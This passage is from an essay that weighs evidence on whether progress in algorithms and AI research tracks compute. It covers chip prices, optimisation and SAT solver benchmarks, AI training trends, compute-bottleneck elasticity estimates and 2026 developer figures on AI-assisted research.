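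| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

The break was less sharp than the story about clock rates suggests. Growth in serial speed had already fallen by almost half around 2000. The second drop coincides with a change of benchmark, and on the older tests speed was still rising by 32 to 34 percent a year in 2005 and 2006. Growth in throughput also slowed. Flamm found a larger slowdown than Coyle and Hampton did, perhaps because he looked only at desktop chips.

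### The dispute over chip prices

Flamm also built a price index for Intel's desktop processors. To compare equivalent chips, he adjusted list prices for features such as clock rate, number of cores and power consumption. These adjusted prices fell by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, then by 10 percent a year until January 2006. They fell by 35 percent a year over the next three years, as Intel responded to its rival AMD, but by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

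Flamm reviews another study, which found that the quality-adjusted prices of Intel's chips kept falling as fast as before. He thinks the most likely explanation for this finding is that the study's statistical model leaves out relevant features. A feature can affect both a chip's production cost and its speed, so a model that includes only speed can badly misestimate price changes. In Flamm's simulated market, equivalent chips got $10 cheaper, but a model that included only speed estimated a fall of $75. The simulation shows how such an error could arise, but not how large it is in the real data.

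Intel's own figures are inconsistent. In 2012 it told investors that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and by 18 percent a year since late 2007. In 2015 it put the earlier declines at only 12 to 18 percent and the latest one at 19 percent, so the decline appeared to have sped up slightly instead of slowing. Flamm suspects that Intel had stopped counting the transistors on actual chips and switched to a theoretical measure of density. Intel's next generation then arrived two years late, which would cut the projected fall in costs from 21 percent a year to less than 10 percent.

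Memory chips provide evidence from outside Intel. Their prices had usually fallen by at least 20 to 30 percent a year. Between 2011 and 2016, Korean export prices for DRAM, the usual main memory in computers, hardly changed, while those for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, fell by about 13 percent a year. But by 2011 three companies accounted for more than 80 percent of DRAM sales, so weak competition may also have kept DRAM prices up. The slowdown in serial speed is more certain than the slowdown in price-performance because the evidence for it doesn't depend on these prices.

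### Specialised chips

Slower progress in ordinary processors also changed which chips were worth designing. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004 but by less than 10 percent a year after 2008. These figures come from government price data, so the dispute over Intel's prices affects them too. If a company designs a chip that runs a single task ten times as fast as an ordinary processor at the same price, ordinary processors improving by 48 percent a year will catch up in about six years, compared with about 24 years at 10 percent.

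Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" and a "slow lane". Tasks such as training neural networks can move to specialised chips because they consist of many similar calculations that can run at once. Other tasks have to stay on ordinary processors, which then improve even more slowly because fewer customers are paying for their development. Making the most advanced chips has also become too expensive for most companies. Of the 25 that made them around 2000, only three were still investing enough to do so by 2018. If Thompson and Spanuth are right, forecasters can no longer use a single rate of hardware progress to predict progress in other fields.

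### Firms whose software needed one fast processor

The switch to multicore chips resembles what economists call a *natural experiment*, an outside event that affects some people much more than others. The physics of heat forced the switch, which software users neither caused nor expected. They lost less if their programs could divide up the work. Eight cores make a program 4.7 times as fast if it can split 90 percent of its work among them, but only 1.8 times as fast if it can split half. This rule is called *Amdahl's law*, and the same arithmetic limits the clerk with the adding machine.

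Neil Thompson, who also worked on the chess and weather study, used this difference to estimate how much firms benefit from better chips. According to the summary of *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), firms whose software was ill-suited to multicore chips gained much less from later hardware improvements than other firms. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it doesn't help narrow the range of elasticities estimated from national data.

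The direction of the effect alone helps show whether tracking is proportional or logarithmic. Firms with ill-suited software kept the speed they already had but stopped getting large improvements. Their productivity should have kept growing at its old rate if tracking is proportional, but they should have fallen behind if it is logarithmic.

The main threat to this conclusion is that firms with ill-suited software may have differed in other ways. If they were older or worse managed, for example, they might have fallen behind even if clock rates had kept rising. Evidence that both groups grew at similar rates before the change would make this less likely. The financial crisis of 2008 came soon after and could also have hurt one group more than the other. Some firms may also have gained by taking customers from competitors with unsuitable software, in which case the difference between the groups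 would exceed the loss to the economy. Even a perfect estimate would measure how much firms gain from using computers, not how much more they invent with them.

### Hanson's explanation for progress in algorithms

In 2013, Hanson tried to explain why algorithms seemed to improve about as fast as hardware, as Grace's evidence suggested. He found this odd because chips come from huge companies, while algorithms come from many people working separately on their own problems. He thought the best explanation was that the pace of hardware sets the pace of algorithms. Programmers may have plenty of good ideas that they can't try until their machines are fast enough. They may also know of better methods that aren't yet worth using because they take too many steps to set up. For example, a method that takes a million steps to set up and one more for each item is faster than a method that takes *n*²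 steps for *n* items only when there are more than about a thousand items. Faster machines make larger problems practical, and people then switch methods.

Whether software and hardware improved by similar amounts depends on how one measures hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites estimates that better software made one kind of optimisation 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and that hardware became 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. But at Flamm's growth rates, a single desktop processor would have become only about 500 to 1,300 times faster over those years. If the relevant measure is serial speed, these algorithms improved far more than the hardware did.

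Hanson's explanation implied that progress should slow down in serial algorithms but continue in parallel ones, because only serial hardware was improving more slowly than before. If he is right, it makes more sense to subsidise hardware research than algorithm research, because better hardware will lead to better algorithms anyway.

The prediction follows more clearly from start-up costs than from the difficulty of trying ideas. Developers usually test a new version of a program on hundreds of problems. They can run all the tests at once on different processors, even if the program uses only one. Cheaper throughput could therefore keep serial algorithms improving after serial speed has stalled.

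### Optimisation programs before and after 2004

Programs called solvers find the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints. A refinery might use *linear programming* to work out how much of each fuel to make. In *mixed-integer programming*, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send, and the solver may have to search an enormous tree of possibilities.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of hardware and software separately in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. For hardware, they ran the same old program on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a modern eight-core Intel processor, where it was about 20 times as fast. At the pace of the late 1990s, twenty years would have made it more than 9,000 times as fast. For software, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine and compared the fastest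 of each generation on each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast at linear programming and 50 times as fast at mixed-integer programming.

The figure of 50 covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. In the most recent test set, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, which the new ones solved in 104 seconds on average. But developers tune their solvers to published test problems, which exaggerates progress. The new solvers could also use up to eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the gain credited to software came from parallel hardware. The study therefore can't show how much serial algorithms alone improved.

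Koch and colleagues also list earlier studies, which make a rough comparison over time possible. The yearly rates follow from the total gains.

| Type of problem | Period | Gain from better software | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1987–2001 | About 1,000-fold | 64% |
| Linear | 1997–2001 | 2.3-fold | 23% |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| Mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | 12-fold | 64% |
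| Mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | 4.7-fold | 17% |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |

Improvement in mixed-integer solvers slowed at about the time that would be expected from Hanson's argument, but improvement in linear solvers seems to have slowed in the late 1990s, when processors were improving fastest. The studies used different problems and time limits, which can change the results enormously. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a surprisingly steady rate.

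A single release can also distort the rate of progress measured over a short period. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one version of the CPLEX solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous one, mostly because its developers had implemented known techniques from a "theoretical backlog". One of these techniques, the Gomory cut, dates from the 1950s. This supports Hanson's suggestion that good methods can go unused for a long time, but not his suggestion that slow computers were the reason.

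Koch and colleagues concluded that hardware gains had mostly ended while solvers were still improving with every release. They think advances in hardware and algorithms are now partly at odds. Better algorithms reduce the number of branches a solver has to search, but extra cores mainly help it search many branches at once. On one problem, the new solver examined 915 branches instead of 687,056, which left little work to share among cores.

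The half of the prediction about parallel hardware has been more accurate recently. No leading solver used graphics processors in 2020. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) presented a linear programming solver that did, but it took about six times as long on average as a leading commercial solver at the same high accuracy. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reported a new version that was roughly three to five times as fast as an earlier solver of the same kind. Young technologies often improve this quickly, so these gains are only weak evidence for the effect of parallel hardware.

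### Old and new logic solvers on old and new machines

SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, allow a cleaner test. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared only solvers that run on a single core. Each solver was given 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019.

Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 each solved between 71 and 93 problems on the new computer, while three from 2016 to 2019 each solved between 77 and 106 on the old one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, at least on these problems.

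Results for solvers from the years in between show when the software improved.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| Siege (2004) | 45 | 93 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The largest gain came between 2004 and 2008, just after clock rates stalled. Later gains look small on the new computer, but MiniSat had left only 22 problems unsolved.

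Other tests with more room for improvement also show continued progress. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same hardware. They were responding to prominent researchers who had said there had been no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Performance jumped around 2006, when solvers began to simplify problems before searching, and again between 2016 and 2020, with the timing depending on the problems. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) likewise found little change from 2016 to 2018 but large gains in 2019 and 2020. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all compete in or organise the competitions, so they have an interest in showing progress. But recent solvers also did best on problems from 2002, so they are probably not just tuned to recent tests.

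The SAT results contradict the prediction that progress in serial algorithms would slow noticeably, while the evidence from optimisation solvers is too mixed to decide. A weaker version of Hanson's idea is still plausible, because some new methods seem to need new machines. MapleSat solved 17 more problems than MiniSat on the 2019 computer, but 7 fewer on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it for modern hardware. CaDiCaL, a solver from 2019, seems to depend less on new machines, since it solved 98 problems on the 1999 computer, compared with MiniSat's 84.

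## Whether AI research follows compute

Progress should follow compute in AI research if it does so anywhere. Logic solvers kept improving after serial speed stalled, but they can run on a single processor core. AI developers use far more hardware. Thousands of chips can share the calculations needed to train a large model, so developers can use almost any amount of throughput they can pay for. AI systems also do some of the research now, so the field offers evidence on both the tool claim and the researcher claim.

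### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better hardware accounts for only a small part of that growth. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so compute per dollar has risen only about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth.

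The growth in computing power sold as AI chips also came more from higher spending than from better performance per dollar. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent about $60 billion, with both figures in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the chips sold in the later quarter had about 40 times the combined throughput.

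| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | Recent years |
| Combined throughput of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Throughput of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 2019–2025 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | Since 2023 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Training compute grew faster, partly because developers also lengthened their training runs, which they can't keep doing at the same rate.

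Hardware improvement doesn't seem to be accelerating. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 49 percent a year over nine years. Epoch AI also puts the average improvement since 2023 at 49 percent a year.

If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at that rate, training compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, which is a quarter of the present pace on a logarithmic scale. If AI progress tracks the logarithm of compute, compute would then contribute only a quarter as much to progress each year, even though hardware was improving as fast as before.

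### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI measures progress with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, though the figures for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, and progress on that measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI also tested four measures of capability by checking which curves best predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them.

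Cheaper chips did not start the speed-up in AI capabilities. Nvidia's Blackwell chips ended the lull in price-performance, but they first sold in large numbers in the last quarter of 2024, after the speed-up had begun. The total supply of new compute doesn't explain it well either, because growth in that supply slowed just as capabilities sped up. According to Epoch AI, the throughput of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

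The surge of 2023 may have produced the better models of 2024, because companies need time to install chips and train models on them. But the effect of a single surge should have faded, and Epoch AI finds that the index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI fits one growth rate to training compute for all the years since 2020, so its estimate can't show whether that growth changed partway through.

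The timing fits a change of method better. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers were also using reinforcement learning more, which rewards a model for good results. One estimate is that reasoning improves a model about as much as ten times as much training compute would, although the model then needs much more compute to answer each question. Developers had found a new way to turn compute into capability, so the same growth in compute could produce faster progress.

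If growing compute caused the whole speed-up, the elasticity was about 0.2, because training compute rose about 25-fold in the roughly two years between the midpoints of the two periods, while the yearly gain in the index rose 1.9-fold. Compute has kept multiplying since then without a further speed-up, which would make the elasticity over that later period zero. These figures treat every index point as an equal amount of progress, which is only a convention, but proportional tracking would need the yearly gain to rise 25-fold.

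Help from AI can't explain the speed-up either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that as late as February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

Compute may also determine how much developers gain from better methods. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress had cut the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

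Gundlach and colleagues began with *ablation* experiments, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7-fold, but all the improvements combined saved only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. The researchers then included estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for models that use only some of their parts for each word, 3-fold for better training data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into units. This brought the combined saving to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

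All these results came from very small models, so they also tested whether the gains grow with scale. They compared two designs. The older one, the LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the words of a training passage at once. The largest transformer they tested had 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training).

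The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the compute developers used in 2023 gives the following gains.

| Change | Estimated gain at the compute levels of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
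| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The first two changes help more at larger scale, and they account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, measured logarithmically. The second corrected a rule that developers used for planning. Under the old rule, which came from an influential 2020 study, most of any extra compute went to a larger model. A 2022 study found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the results diverge as models grow.

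As compute increases, the transformer's errors fall faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who trains the same kind of transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year, compared with someone using an LSTM. This implies that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.2. This apparent gain requires no new invention, and the developer is no more efficient than with the previous year's transformer.

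Sorting methods behave the same way, since a good one has a bigger advantage on longer lists. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore comes from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the smallest scales, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

If they are right, a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from better methods, which would support a version of Hanson's idea that hardware sets the pace of progress in algorithms. The slowdown could also delay the discovery of new methods, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, and researchers without the compute for a large test would abandon it.

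However, the experiments are a weak basis for exact numbers. The figure of 352 depends on extending a trend from tiny models to ones trained with far more compute, and a small error in the trend's slope becomes a large error in the result. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but not LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with one simple training method, which researchers long believed was inherently bad for transformers until a study found settings that made it nearly as good as the standard one.

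The amount of progress to explain is also uncertain. The reconstructed gains fall short of the original estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small improvements could account for the difference. But a later analysis suggests that the original estimate was about ten times too high, in which case there is no shortfall to explain. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than the 88 percent figure.

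### The compute behind 36 innovations

A method may take a lot of compute to use at full scale even if inventing it took very little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

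The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, around a three-hundredth of the figure Gundlach and colleagues use to represent a single training run in 2023. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to get mathematically identical results. Some of these still took many chips to test because they were methods for making chips work together.

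Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would have been possible to develop under a strict limit on compute. About half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that developers now buy by the hundred thousand. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

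That seems too confident, because the estimates cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failures, earlier work that the inventors built on, later tests that showed the method still worked in large models, and the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some innovations needed less compute than their inventors used.

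AI innovations have been taking more compute to develop. Excluding those that needed almost none, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Good methods might be getting harder to find, but researchers may also just run bigger experiments when they have more chips. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about a thousand H100s, and a limit on compute that did little harm in the past could become a serious obstacle.

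Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but most of its advantage appeared only after developers had thousands of chips.

### The argument that compute would hold back automated researchers

The more ambitious forecasts assume that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up without new hardware. Sceptics reply that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a fixed supply of chips would limit how fast research can go.

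Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs a version of this argument from Epoch AI. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research and the two inputs started with equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Other estimates from the wider economy give limits between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

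The history of AI is hard to reconcile with such strong complementarity. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in the thirteen years to 2025, while research labour grew by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If the elasticity were 0.7 and compute and labour had started with equal shares of research spending, compute would have become so abundant that its share fell below 2 percent. But researchers' salaries were only about a third of the cost of developing models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Labour would also be the scarce input today under this formula, so adding automated researchers should speed up research enormously, whereas the sceptics conclude the opposite.

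Sceptics can answer that the important input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. If the largest models need a thousand times as much compute as before, a laboratory with a thousand times as much compute can run no more of these experiments than it used to.

Forethought objects that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good objection if the whole industry shares what it learns, but a weaker one for a single company, which could have kept running the same number of large experiments by raising its budget. Researchers may also learn what they need from much smaller experiments, though Gundlach's results suggest that small ones can miss the most valuable improvements.

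Forethought adds that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automating research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and the new researchers might also think faster or better than people. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that better researchers could get much more out of the same chips.

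Forethought's author guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at at least 32 times today's pace. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, within a year, better software alone will do as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He presents both estimates as judgements. Even if compute were not scarce, Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would still apply.

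### Two conflicting estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies themselves. Their data consists of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies should have bought more of it per employee. If the two are good substitutes, they should have bought a lot more. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

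ln(*C*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *C* is research compute, *L* the number of employees, *w* the wage, *r* the price of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then added the size of each company's training runs to the equation, so that it counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing operations got cheaper over the decade, while the cost of an experiment on a near-frontier model rose faster than wages.

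The difference matters because, with an elasticity below 1, automated researchers could set off an explosion on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas got *easier* to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without their help.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. According to one news report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the second estimate nearly worthless. The equation has research compute on the left and training compute on the right, and they assumed the first is always a third of the second. A regression on such data will tend to find that the two rise together, which in this model means an elasticity near zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong because they assumed a constant number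 of frontier experiments.

The true ratio may have been very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The definitions may not match exactly, but outsiders evidently know very little about how these companies divide their compute.

The first estimate is better but still weak. Chips got cheaper while companies were scaling up training for many other reasons, and the estimated effect of price includes much of that growth. The number of employees also includes people who do no research. The study doesn't settle whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements.

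### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole relationship between compute and labour. Yudkowsky and Moravec simply assumed feedback strong enough to run away, while this model asks how strong it is at present. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or training compute, if

(λ/β) × *u* × *m* > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *u* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, and *m* is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e. (Cunningham and colleagues use different symbols.)

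They measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research input. Efficiency has tripled each year and research input has roughly tripled, so the ratio is about 1. It is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the American economy. They estimate that *m*, the slope of the line relating the index to the logarithm of training compute, is about 6.5. The condition then requires *u* to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

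If researchers make algorithms 10 percent more efficient, the index rises by about 0.6 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort rises by about 10 percent, just enough to produce the next 10 percent gain in efficiency at the same pace. If effort rose by less, each gain would take longer than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

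The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Engineering is also only part of research, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by less. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is less certain than it looks because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with those estimates if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

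| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Threshold per index point (logarithmic percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 42 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 18 |
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 15 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages of development | 7 |

With the highest estimate, the present response of 9 percent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The slope of 6.5 is also uncertain. With training compute growing fivefold and efficiency tripling each year, that slope implies that the index should rise by nearly 18 points a year, but it has risen by 14. A slope of 5.2 would match the observed rise and would raise the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration to 19 percent.

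The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability, which Gundlach's results contradict. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. Even if automated researchers could then invent excellent methods, capability would stop rising until developers had enough chips to use them. In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

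### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies have published several figures on how much their models help with research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first four in the table. The last comes from the website Globaia, which summarises METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

| What changed | Increase | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8-fold | Anthropic |
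| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | About 4-fold | The staff, in a survey by Anthropic |
| Productivity of technical workers in early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | The workers, in a survey by METR |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models, over six months to July 2026 | 100-fold | OpenAI |
| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2-fold | METR |

At Anthropic, the amount of code rose more than the productivity that staff reported, which rose more than the pace of progress. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different dates and models, but we would expect this pattern if AI speeds up writing code much more than the rest of research. In that case, the fourfold and eightfold figures would be poor guides to how much faster research is going.

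The share of OpenAI's research compute used by these models rose a hundredfold in six months, but it started at 1 percent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 percent. The increase may therefore be much smaller than it sounds. It shows that OpenAI found the models worth running on a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how much research they did.

Anthropic also tested its models' judgement by comparing their research decisions with those of its own researchers. Its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. This comparison is more relevant than the amount of code, because sceptics often name judgement as the part of research that will be hardest for AI to replace. However, Anthropic ran the test on its own models.

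METR's estimate is the most important of these results because it concerns progress itself and comes from outside the company. If AI caused the whole doubling, and it happened over the same 16 index points, each point raised the pace of research by about 4 percent, well below the threshold. But if most of the doubling came with the last four or five points, each of those points raised the pace by close to 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point has been growing.

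Public benchmarks show no such speed-up so far. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index showed about six months of progress in two months when Mythos appeared, while outside estimates for Epoch AI's version put the model on the existing trend. Nobody has clearly explained the difference. METR's assessment relies on Anthropic's version and includes unreleased Anthropic models, so outsiders can't repeat it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

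Even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, the increase could be temporary. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, and after that the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up would again limit progress.

More compute may also explain part of the doubling, because AI companies were adding chips rapidly over the same period. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how much compute Anthropic's researchers had and how they used it, but companies publish almost nothing about this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety research, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.
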